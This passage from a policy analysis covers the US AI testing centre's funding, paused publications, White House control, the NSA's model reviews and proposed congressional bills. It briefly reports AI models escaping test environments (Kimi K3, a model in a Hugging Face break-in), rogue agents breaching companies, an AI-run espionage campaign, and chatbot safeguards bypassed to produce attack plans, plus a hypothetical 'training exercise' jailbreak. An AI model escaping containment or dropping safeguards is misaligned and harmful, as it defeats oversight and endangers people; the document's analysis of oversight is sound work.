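It is unclear why Fall left. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. According to ExecutiveGov, a department official indicated that the job had been interim from the outset. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sent Commerce Secretary Lutnick a letter on 13 August. Khanna (2026) first wrote that Fall had resigned, then cited reports that the White House had ousted both directors.

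Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST only since 3 June, became the centre's acting head while still running the rest of the measurement agency. Commerce promised to announce a new director of the centre within weeks, but it still had no permanent leader on 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

### Money and staff

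The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. Transformer put British funding at almost six times that amount, so both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The $10 million figure is a better guide to what the centre can plan on, because the loan covers only two years.

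The $9 billion that the White House approved in May for the spy agencies' AI chips is 900 times the centre's annual funding. In late June the House Science Committee worked on a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would raise the centre's funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule barred them from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling.

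UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. The American team is well regarded, and in July it still included the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. The Associated Press reported that people had left during the year but didn't say how many. In an office this small, a few departures could leave nobody who knows how to run a particular test.

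### What the centre stopped publishing

In early June, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put EO 14409 into effect. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 9 June, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises it. The instruction came as concern grew that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

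Two reports on Chinese models appeared after that, both in July. One was the centre's detailed assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a week after the Journal's story. The other was the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. Either the pause covered only American models or officials made exceptions for Chinese ones.

| Subject | Before the June instruction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities and security of Chinese models | Several reports, the last on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, then apparently nothing |
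| Censorship and propaganda in Chinese models | Results for DeepSeek's 2025 models and Kimi K2 Thinking, but not for DeepSeek V4 Pro | No results |
| American models | Full reports on two models in late 2024, then mostly scores for comparison | Scores for comparison in the July reports |

The centre left censorship results out of its DeepSeek report more than a month before the June instruction, so the instruction can't explain their absence. Khanna called the omission a "critical gap" and asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Someone may have decided to drop these tests, or a small staff may have given priority to testing models' hacking ability.

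The centre had published little about American models since 2024, so for those models the instruction mainly removed the prospect of outsiders reading an American government tester's findings on Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6. Transformer noted that the developers' safety reports on those models listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by the Commerce centre. The American testers may have found nothing to add, or their findings may have stayed private.

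By 1 August, officials had finished the review framework that was supposed to explain the pause, but the pause has continued. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Late that month, the centre's page on the NIST website still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment under its news.

### Questions from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected early. In his letter of 26 June, he argued that published findings help other researchers and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two bodies to work together, with the centre free to publish "to the extent possible". That wording would have allowed the centre to release the scores while keeping a dangerous technique secret.

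The five Democratic senators who asked for a public framework on 3 August also asked what roles the Commerce Department, NIST, the centre and the NSA each had. Their letter, U.S. Senate (2026), listed the first three separately, although the centre is part of NIST and NIST is part of the Commerce Department. The senators gave the administration 30 days to reply.

Khanna set a deadline of 1 September and asked for the specific reasons for the directors' departures, the removal of the web page on the May agreements and the block on reports. The letter also raised a new incident from August, in which Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. Khanna asked how the department would measure the risks of such models while the centre had no permanent director.

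### Two managers in the White House

Khanna sent these questions to Lutnick, who had been sharing control of the centre for months. A senior Commerce official told The Information that around April Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the report on 12 October.

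Neither man was an obvious supporter of the centre. Kratsios had wanted NIST to return to standards work, and Cairncross's office proposed a rival evaluation centre about a month after the invitation.

The centre also had little say in June's biggest decision about a model. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the export-control letter led the company to take it offline, according to Transformer, and Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. But it was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles who pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the outcome.

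By October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that there had been problems coordinating with Commerce and the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI. The Information did not name the three officials.

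In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear which office they meant, or whether this arrangement implemented the October plan or replaced it.

With a formal transfer, Congress would at least know whom to question. Under an informal reporting line, the centre's staff can take instructions from the White House while Raman and Lutnick remain formally responsible for them, so each side can blame the other if a report never appears.

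### From CAISI to CAISSI

The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and ordered the whole executive branch to use the term, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The NSA's AI Security Center was renamed in the same style.

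The centre's name probably changed around the end of September. Khanna still used "CAISI" in mid-August, and Reuters used "CAISSI" on 12 October. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), evidently its old AI topic page with a new title, was last modified on 30 September. The centre's tasks hardly changed, so the new name is not evidence that it now tests for superintelligence in the usual sense of AI that far surpasses people.

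### A spy chief for domestic policy

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. It is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and to "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans". Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) gives these members:

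| Member | Main job |
|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (leader) | Director of national intelligence |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law |
| Emil Michael | The Pentagon's chief technology officer |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency |

The group reports to Trump and Wiles. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. None of the four members named runs the Commerce centre or the NSA, and the announcement assigned the group no testing, so it is not the evaluation centre that Cairncross's office had wanted under Clayton's post. The White House told the Associated Press in November that Trump had formally established the group and had commissioned a report on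 AI risks from a different body, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. This is an unusual job for the head of an intelligence community that works mainly on foreign threats. The appointment doesn't loosen the legal limits on what the spy agencies may collect about Americans, because a president can't change a statute by forming a task force. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he has more experience of regulating companies than most intelligence directors.

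The combination has a practical advantage, because an official who reads secret reports on Chinese laboratories can judge whether a rule for American companies would make them lose their lead. But consumer groups and churches will be arguing with someone whose evidence they can't see. The appointment is also likely to strengthen the fear Commerce officials raised in May that companies and other countries would distrust testing linked to spy agencies.

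### Muted findings or more influence?

Critics of the White House reporting line worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". In August the Commerce Department removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to a letter to Lutnick from Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat. Wyden (2026) focused on the census and economic statistics, but named NIST among the bodies whose data the public relies on.

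There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But the halt in reports makes this hard to check, because outsiders can't tell whether officials suppressed a result or the test never took place. In car safety, by contrast, government researchers publish their crash-test data, so buyers don't have to trust an official summary.

Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June lend this some support. The centre tested Anthropic's model, but better-connected officials decided what to do about it. A tester based in the White House might at least take part in such decisions.

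Still, Kratsios and Cairncross had been helping to manage the centre since about April, and in that time it lost a second director and its public reports. Its annual allocation remained $10 million in November. Congress has to approve any increase, so the president's attention would help only if he asked lawmakers for the money.

Britain offers a better argument for keeping a testing body close to the head of government. UK AISI has moved closer to the prime minister and has continued to publish results that embarrass developers and worry ministers. The American centre could be just as close to the president and stay credible if its staff could publish in the same way.

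### The work that continues

Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as before. Over the summer and autumn, developers took their warnings about encryption to both the centre and the NSA, so they evidently still saw the centre as a useful contact.

The centre's role in the new review is less certain. Transformer cited reports that the centre would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, but officials had apparently not settled NIST's part by August. In October Reuters wrote that the centre had a role in testing models before deployment, but did not describe that role. Staff might be running the biological and chemical tests that the NSA's benchmark leaves out, or only advising on how to design the hacking tasks. Kimi K3 appears to be the last model for which the centre has published results.

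## Whether separating foreign intelligence from domestic testing leaves gaps

An intelligence agency now reviews American models, while the civilian office that used to compare them with Chinese ones has apparently published no results since July 2026. The line between foreign intelligence and domestic testing is therefore less strict than it sounds. American law lets an intelligence agency test a model if the developer hands it over, but makes it very hard for the agency to learn about a model that an American developer does not share.

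### What intelligence agencies may do at home

The National Security Act of 1947 created the CIA but denied it police powers and any internal security role. That ban doesn't cover the NSA, which President Truman set up in 1952. The NSA's main limits are the surveillance statutes and *Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and President George W. Bush amended in 2008.

The order restricts what intelligence agencies may collect about "United States persons". These include citizens and permanent residents, and also companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls them. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore count as United States persons, but DeepSeek doesn't. A Chinese company's American subsidiary would also count, unless the Chinese government controlled it.

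Agencies may collect foreign intelligence inside the United States, but not to learn about the domestic activities of United States persons. Foreign intelligence means information about foreign governments, organisations and people, or about international terrorists. The abilities of an unreleased model in San Francisco don't fit that definition. The NSA therefore can't tap the developer's phones or break into its servers to find out what the model can do. Before an agency uses any technique that would require a warrant in a criminal case, the attorney general must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

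Agencies may, however, collect public information and information they get with the consent of "the person concerned". A developer consents when it gives the NSA a model, and any model weights it publishes are public information. Agencies may also sign contracts with American companies, in some cases without revealing who the customer is, so the NSA could buy access to a released model.

But a company can't consent for its customers. If a developer sent the NSA real conversations to show how people misuse a model, it would be passing on information about people who hadn't consented. The order also doesn't define how voluntary the consent must be, which matters when the government asking for a model can also restrict its export.

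The NSA director has a separate authority as "National Manager" for national security systems, the government computers that carry classified information, support intelligence work or control troops and weapons. Trump relied on this authority for some of the tasks he gave the NSA in NSPM-11 (White House, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026). It covers a commercial model only where the government uses the model for such work. The NSA can help set security rules for a copy on a Pentagon network, but not for the copy the public uses.

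Privacy advocates still think the NSA has too much freedom. EPIC's *Executive Order 12333* argues that a clause in the original text, which let the agency carry out "administrative and technical support activities" inside the United States, seems to have made unwarranted surveillance possible. Since 2008 the NSA's clause has been limited to support for cover arrangements, but a similar clause for all the intelligence agencies is broader. This is a good reason to monitor what the NSA does with a model it receives, but a weaker reason to stop the agency from testing one.

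The order also lets intelligence agencies lend equipment, technical knowledge or experts to any other department, but a general counsel must approve each loan of experts. NSA specialists could therefore work regularly alongside the Commerce centre's testers without a change in the law.

### Why intelligence estimates leave out American abilities

Custom also limits the agencies. Their most formal joint judgement on a subject is a National Intelligence Estimate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011), these estimates focus on foreign developments and do not directly compare American and foreign capabilities. The subjects listed in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Mission Integration* fit this description. They include North Korea's nuclear weapons, Chinese activities in space and Taliban rule in Afghanistan.

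The same is true of the annual threat assessment by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), which covers worldwide threats to American security. AI was a major theme this year, including its use in combat and economic competition, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). But the assessment is about threats from abroad, so it isn't meant to judge how good American models are.

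A net assessment compares the two sides, and Congress has suffered from not having one. In late 1990 intelligence analysts predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators, including the chairmen of the intelligence and armed services committees, voted against the war largely because of that prediction. The ground war ended within days. A former staff member complained that the intelligence committee had never received "blue team" information about American forces, such as the plan to use stealth aircraft.

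Analysts could mislead policymakers about AI in the same way. They might correctly judge that a Chinese model needs two days to turn a newly announced flaw in power-station software into a working attack. If they assessed only the model, they would leave out how long American operators take to repair the flaw. Two days would be alarming if repairs took a month, but much less so if operators could finish them overnight.

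The comparison with 1990 has limits. The government already had the facts about its stealth aircraft, whereas companies hold the most important facts about American AI. But AI models are easier to assess than armies, because testers can give two models the same tasks.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had done this sort of work since 1973. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, said the office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, twice what the Commerce centre gets in a year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed on 13 March 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025). Four months later, the White House asked his department to help compare American and rival security services' use of AI.

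It is unclear whether the office still exists. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment* describes it as restored with a smaller budget. But in August 2026 a Department of Defense (2026) list put Net Assessment among "former and disestablished positions". Both could be right if the office was restored without its senior post.

### What the 9/11 Commission found

Much of the worry about separating foreign and domestic work goes back to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the attacks "fell into the void between the foreign and domestic threats". Agencies that dealt with foreign threats expected attacks overseas, while domestic agencies looked for terrorists already living in the United States. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it.

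The domestic agencies also had no plan. The officials who briefed them on 5 July 2001 talked mainly about threats overseas, didn't ask what the agencies intended to do, and told them not to issue warnings based on the briefing.

Secrecy rules made things worse. In June 2001 an FBI analyst showed surveillance photographs to agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of an American warship. The analyst also had NSA reports that linked one of the men, the future September 11 hijacker Khalid al Mihdhar, to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The New York agents would have recognised the facility from another case. But the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission, so the analyst did not mention them.

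The precedent fits AI best when a foreign attacker uses an American model. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites Anthropic's report, in autumn 2025, of a large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. Anthropic attributed the campaign to Chinese state hackers, who had used its own model, Claude. Finding both the hackers and what Claude could do for them would have required foreign intelligence as well as a test of the model.

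The situation is quite different in other respects. The hijackers were hiding, whereas the large developers mostly volunteer their models for testing. The commission also found that in 2001 nobody was firmly in charge of managing a case. The NSA director is now in charge for hacking, but nobody is for biology, so the commission's criticism applies much better to biology.

The 9/11 Commission distinguished cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and asks others for help, from joint action, in which people from different agencies define it together from the start. The founders of TRAINS wanted joint action, since members would develop tests together. Under EO 14409 several departments build the hacking benchmark, but the NSA director then makes the determination after consulting a few officials, which is closer to cooperation.

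The commission recommended a single centre for intelligence and planning against terrorism. It admitted that the proposal might "concentrate too much power in one place", and called this its most serious disadvantage. Critics of the NSA's role in testing now make much the same objection.

### Four models in December 2026

The effect of the current arrangements depends on the model. The table covers four hypothetical models, including three American ones from a developer that has an agreement with the Commerce centre.

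| Model | Who may test it | Which federal body must test it | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, strong at hacking, due for release next month | The NSA and other agencies in the voluntary review; the Commerce centre; UK AISI, if the developer offers access | None, but if the developer asks, the NSA director decides whether the model is covered | The NSA and the officials who advise its director; the developer "as appropriate" |
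| American, strong at hacking, used only inside the company | The same bodies, but only if the developer offers access with no release planned | None | The developer and anyone it chooses to tell |
| American, weak at hacking, strong in biology | The Commerce centre; the Energy Department's laboratories and UK AISI, if the developer offers access | None, but the Commerce centre has a general task of leading unclassified tests for biological risks | The tester and usually the developer; other agencies if the tester shares it |
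| Chinese, with downloadable weights | Anyone with enough hardware | None, but the Commerce centre has a general task of assessing rivals' systems, and the director of national intelligence must give priority to studying threatening foreign AI | Whoever runs the test; the public only if the tester publishes |

No public rule requires a federal body to test any of these models. Officials can most easily test the Chinese model, because its developer has released the weights, and they would find the model held inside an American company the hardest to get access to.

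If the developer of the model that is strong in biology asked the government whether the model was a covered frontier model, the correct answer would be no, because that label depends only on hacking ability. A customer who heard this might think the government had found the model harmless.

These cases point to five possible gaps: no joint comparison of American and foreign systems, dangers other than hacking, models that developers never release, results that don't reach the people who need them, and an NSA that both exploits and repairs software flaws. Only the gap for unreleased models is caused mainly by the law. The others come mostly from how presidents and officials have assigned the work, and a shortage of money worsens the gap in biology.

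### Comparing American and foreign systems

No public directive now requires anyone to compare the best American models with the best foreign ones. In the White House memorandum, Trump told the director of national intelligence to study foreign AI, while the NSA reviews American models under a separate order. The comparison is still on the Commerce centre's task list, but that list comes from the commerce secretary, and the centre can compare only models it can run.

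This gap is smaller in practice than the formal division of work implies. The Commerce centre and UK AISI have already tested Chinese and American models on the same tasks. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works for the government, has also tested models from both countries and ranked them in a "Cyber Weapon Index". The company concludes that America needs "cyber overmatch", but it sells cyber services, so that conclusion deserves more caution than the scores. Still, the project shows that a private company can make such a comparison. The NSA spies on foreign targets and sees the results of the American reviews, so it could be making a better one in secret.

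Public comparisons of Chinese and American AI leave out unreleased models. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec says China runs models that aren't publicly available, so the real gap between the two countries may be smaller or larger than it appears. American developers have unreleased models too.

For example, suppose the best public Chinese model is five months behind the best public American one. If American developers have unreleased models four months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese developers have unreleased models one month ahead of theirs, the real gap is eight months (5 + 4 − 1). If the Chinese models are four months ahead and the American ones are one month ahead, the gap is only two months (5 + 1 − 4). Policymakers might want very different export rules in the two cases. To find out which is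 true, analysts need both secret intelligence on China and access to unreleased American models.

A full net assessment would require more than that. Booz Allen argues that testing a model alone understates the risk, because attackers give it tools and software that let it act on its own. Analysts would also have to judge how quickly each side's hackers could use their models and how quickly the other side could repair its systems.

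The gap exists because no one has been assigned to make such a comparison. No law stops the director of national intelligence from asking for one, and the rule that estimates cover only foreign countries is a tradition. Money is a minor obstacle, judging by the old Pentagon office's budget.

### Dangers other than hacking

The Congressional Research Service described EO 14409 as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety (such as making models act according to human values) to AI security (such as protection from cyberattacks). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, noted that the White House finished the review framework weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. Officials were to test how well a model can hack, but the order doesn't call for testing whether it will hack without permission.

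In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gave new evidence of dangers beyond hacking. Its investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed attack plans, and the models' safeguards failed to stop them, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026).

GAO judged the plans viable, but that doesn't show how much the chatbots helped. A determined person might have written a similar plan with a search engine, and only an uplift study could measure the difference. The result is stronger evidence about safeguards. It is also significant because it came from an auditor with no role in the review.

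Defenders of the arrangement can fairly reply that the NSA's review was not meant to be the only test. Keeping the NSA out of biology makes sense because it has no special expertise there. The Commerce centre's tasks include biological and chemical risks, and the members of TRAINS include ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. In July, NIST also announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). However, its stated purpose is to grade performance, which is different from looking for dangerous abilities.

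This reply shows that the government has people who could test the model that is strong in biology, but not that they would test it. Officials have a benchmark, a threshold and a named person who decides for hacking, but the public record shows none of these for biology, so a busy office could skip a model without breaking any rule. TRAINS doesn't solve this because, although its members can lend experts, it has no public duty to test every important model.

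The gap is due first to Trump's choice to limit the review to hacking, and second to a lack of money. The Commerce centre has to cover biology, chemistry and Chinese models on about $10 million a year, and good uplift studies take months. More money wouldn't help immediately, because few people understand both biological weapons and AI. The 9/11 Commission saw the same problem in counterterrorism, where several agencies were building separate analysis units with "not enough experienced experts to go around". If every agency built its own biology tests, they would compete for the same people.

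### Models that developers never release

Under EO 14409, the government gets 30 days of access to a model before its planned release to trusted partners. If a developer uses a model only for its own research, there is no planned release, so the 30 days never begin.

Unreleased models have already caused harm. Booz Allen says the model in the Hugging Face break-in discovered new software flaws by itself and escaped from its test environment. The weaknesses in encryption that alarmed officials this autumn also came from unreleased models.

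The government has some ways to learn about such models before release. Developers may ask for a decision on a model that is still "under development", according to the Federal Register text of the order. NSPM-11 also tells the NSA and others to form partnerships with willing companies, which can include joint red-teaming, security research and help with vetting staff. The encryption case shows that companies sometimes volunteer important discoveries, and they can report them faster than an outside tester could find them.

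But all of these routes depend on the developer's cooperation, and if it refuses, the NSA can't spy on the company instead. Counterintelligence investigators could act if Chinese agents were trying to steal the model, but they would be looking for the thieves and might learn little about what the model could do.

This gap comes partly from the law, but mainly from developers having no duty to report to the government. Letting the NSA spy on American companies would be a drastic way to get information that the government could require them to report. Biden's 2023 order did require companies to report their own safety tests on large models they were training, whether or not they planned to release them. Since Trump revoked that order, federal testers have had to wait for developers to invite them.

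### Results that don't reach the people who need them

Test results can move into the intelligence agencies more easily than out of them. Under the 1981 White House order, every department head must give the director of national intelligence access to information relevant to national security, unless the law or the president excludes it. The order covers the commerce secretary, so Jay Clayton, the current director, could presumably ask to see the Commerce centre's findings.

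No public rule requires the NSA to share its results with the Commerce centre. NSM-25 required agencies to send their safety test results to US AISI within 30 days, but that requirement lapsed when Trump replaced the memorandum in June.

This matters because a weakness found in one field often exists in others. For example, if NSA testers found that the American hacking model dropped its safeguards when a user claimed to be running a training exercise, the same trick might work for questions about viruses. The Commerce centre's biology testers could check this in an afternoon if they knew about it, but otherwise they might never try it.

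Hickok points out that developers without security clearances may not learn how their own models scored. The NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and judges models against it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outside party with the right expertise can catch errors. Civilian testing has not always been much more open. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either.

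The strongest counterargument is that officials talk to each other whether or not a directive requires it. The NSA and the Commerce centre both belong to TRAINS, and in May NIST reported that agencies regularly gave feedback through it. Officials from across the administration reportedly take part in the new reviews. When the encryption warning arrived, the NSA quickly published instructions based on it.

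TRAINS probably covers part of this gap. But its best-documented work is NSA specialists commenting on civilian tests, as they did for o1. There is no public sign that civilians see the NSA's own results, or that the taskforce has been active since June.

Information can also go missing between agencies when their staff get on well and want to share it. The 9/11 Commission gave an example from January 2001, when a source shared by the CIA and FBI identified a senior al-Qaeda figure in a photograph. The CIA officer who handled the interview was a friend of the FBI agent there, but the FBI's investigators didn't learn of the identification until after the attacks. The source spoke almost no English, the officer usually didn't translate for the agent, and the detail went into internal CIA reports that the agent couldn't read.

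This gap comes from how agencies are tasked and from choices about secrecy. The president could fix it by restoring the old 30-day rule, which would require no new staff or law.

### An agency that both exploits and repairs flaws

A software flaw that nobody else knows about is useful for both of the NSA's jobs, spying and defence. If the agency tells the manufacturer, everyone can repair the flaw, including the foreign governments it spies on. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can go on using it, but so can any criminal or foreign spy who finds it.

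The government has a procedure for this choice called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. ("Equities" here means the interests at stake.) Under a charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the manufacturer submits it for review. Other agencies with an interest can comment, and a board tries to agree on whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret, voting if it can't. Members consider how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how valuable it is for intelligence.

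The NSA is the board's secretariat, but the members also include civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, so they have a say before the NSA can keep a flaw for itself. One weakness is that agreements with companies or foreign partners can limit what the government may disclose. If a developer's confidentiality terms covered everything testers found with its model, some flaws might never go through the normal process.

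Trump's order also leaves unclear what happens to a flaw that the NSA finds while reviewing a model. It doesn't mention the equities process or explain how that process fits with the Treasury's clearinghouse for flaws. NSA testers could send the flaw for immediate repair or refer it to the equities board.

AI could also find far more flaws than a board can discuss. Anthropic said that six weeks after it launched its Mythos project, researchers and partners had found more than 23,000 flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects (Cimpanu (2026), in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*). A board that spent ten minutes on each flaw would need almost two years of 40-hour weeks to discuss them all.

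That comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. Private researchers found these flaws, so the equities process doesn't apply to them, and many may be minor. Resilient Cyber reported that early in the project, the company VulnCheck could link only one entry in the public catalogue of flaws directly to the project. But government testers with a similar model could soon have their own long list of flaws.

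The NSA's double role gives it a reason to delay repairs. The newsletter also mentioned reports that the agency was using Mythos itself. There is no public evidence that it has withheld a flaw found during a review. The role also has advantages, because people who break into real networks know which flaws are dangerous.

AI may also give agencies less reason to keep software flaws secret. If a model that will soon be on sale can find a flaw, China's hackers can probably find it too, so the NSA gains little by waiting to disclose it. This reasoning is weaker for a model that only the developer and the government can use. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. An agency with early access could therefore have several months to use a flaw before others were likely to find it, while American hospitals ran the same faulty software.

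No law required Trump to give the review to an agency with both jobs, so this gap also comes from how the work was assigned. If a civilian office ran the tests, the NSA could still learn about the flaws and argue for keeping some of them secret, but someone outside the agency would know they existed.

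## Late 2026: proposals for a different division

Most of the serious proposals in Congress would give the lead to the Commerce Department, which lost influence over testing to the NSA in June. None had become law by early December 2026. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

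### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills with a similar structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
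|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats; Rep. Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release |
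| Status | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

Trahan wrote the original FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and they introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Under that version, the government would license private verifiers to audit developers. In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model, even one a company used only internally. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

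The July bill would also have stopped states from passing new laws on some of the same subjects. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, but the two are still talking.

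Supporters of private verifiers argue that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. In an endorsement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, called for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the July bill, points to the bill's most serious problem. An office without enough experts of its own would have to trust the verifiers it was supposed to supervise.

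Congress could fix this with more funding and higher salaries. In an earlier draft called the Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan proposed $100 million a year for the Commerce centre and salaries above the normal government scale, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring a licence. An understaffed regulator could delay harmless models for months, and a president could use licences to punish companies. But officials already ask companies to delay models, and Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A licensing law could at least require officials to give written reasons that a company could challenge in court.

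A licence for release wouldn't by itself cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, supported putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. These monitors could see such models if the law gave them access.

The SAFE AI Act deals with unreleased models most directly, because government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. The Commerce centre could also make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the centre could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

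The obvious objection to the SAFE AI Act is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. In April UK AISI estimated that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, and at that rate they would grow about 23-fold (2^4.5) in that time. The sponsors' answer is to give the commerce secretary, almost immediately, an emergency power to halt dangerous models. But without evaluators in the companies, the secretary would have to rely on tips, as Commerce apparently did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

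Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to see its problems the way its staff do. Moving them between companies would reduce that risk. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Senator Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January, published a framework in October that combines government and private testing, with NIST setting the standards. An aide said that tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be better at checking whether AI agents deceive their operators (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). The framework, which has no legislative text yet, resembles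 Biden's division of testing by type of risk but adds private testers.

### Who should pay for testing

The earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have made developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire a licensed verifier, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This saves public money, but a verifier that keeps finding serious problems may lose its client to a more lenient competitor. The July FRONTIER Act would have had the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Those reports would help Congress notice a problem, but probably after some lenient audits had happened. Congress could instead charge developers a fee and let the regulator choose each verifier.

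The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that private testing is worth building from scratch for about five frontier developers. It suggests government testers could be faster and more independent.

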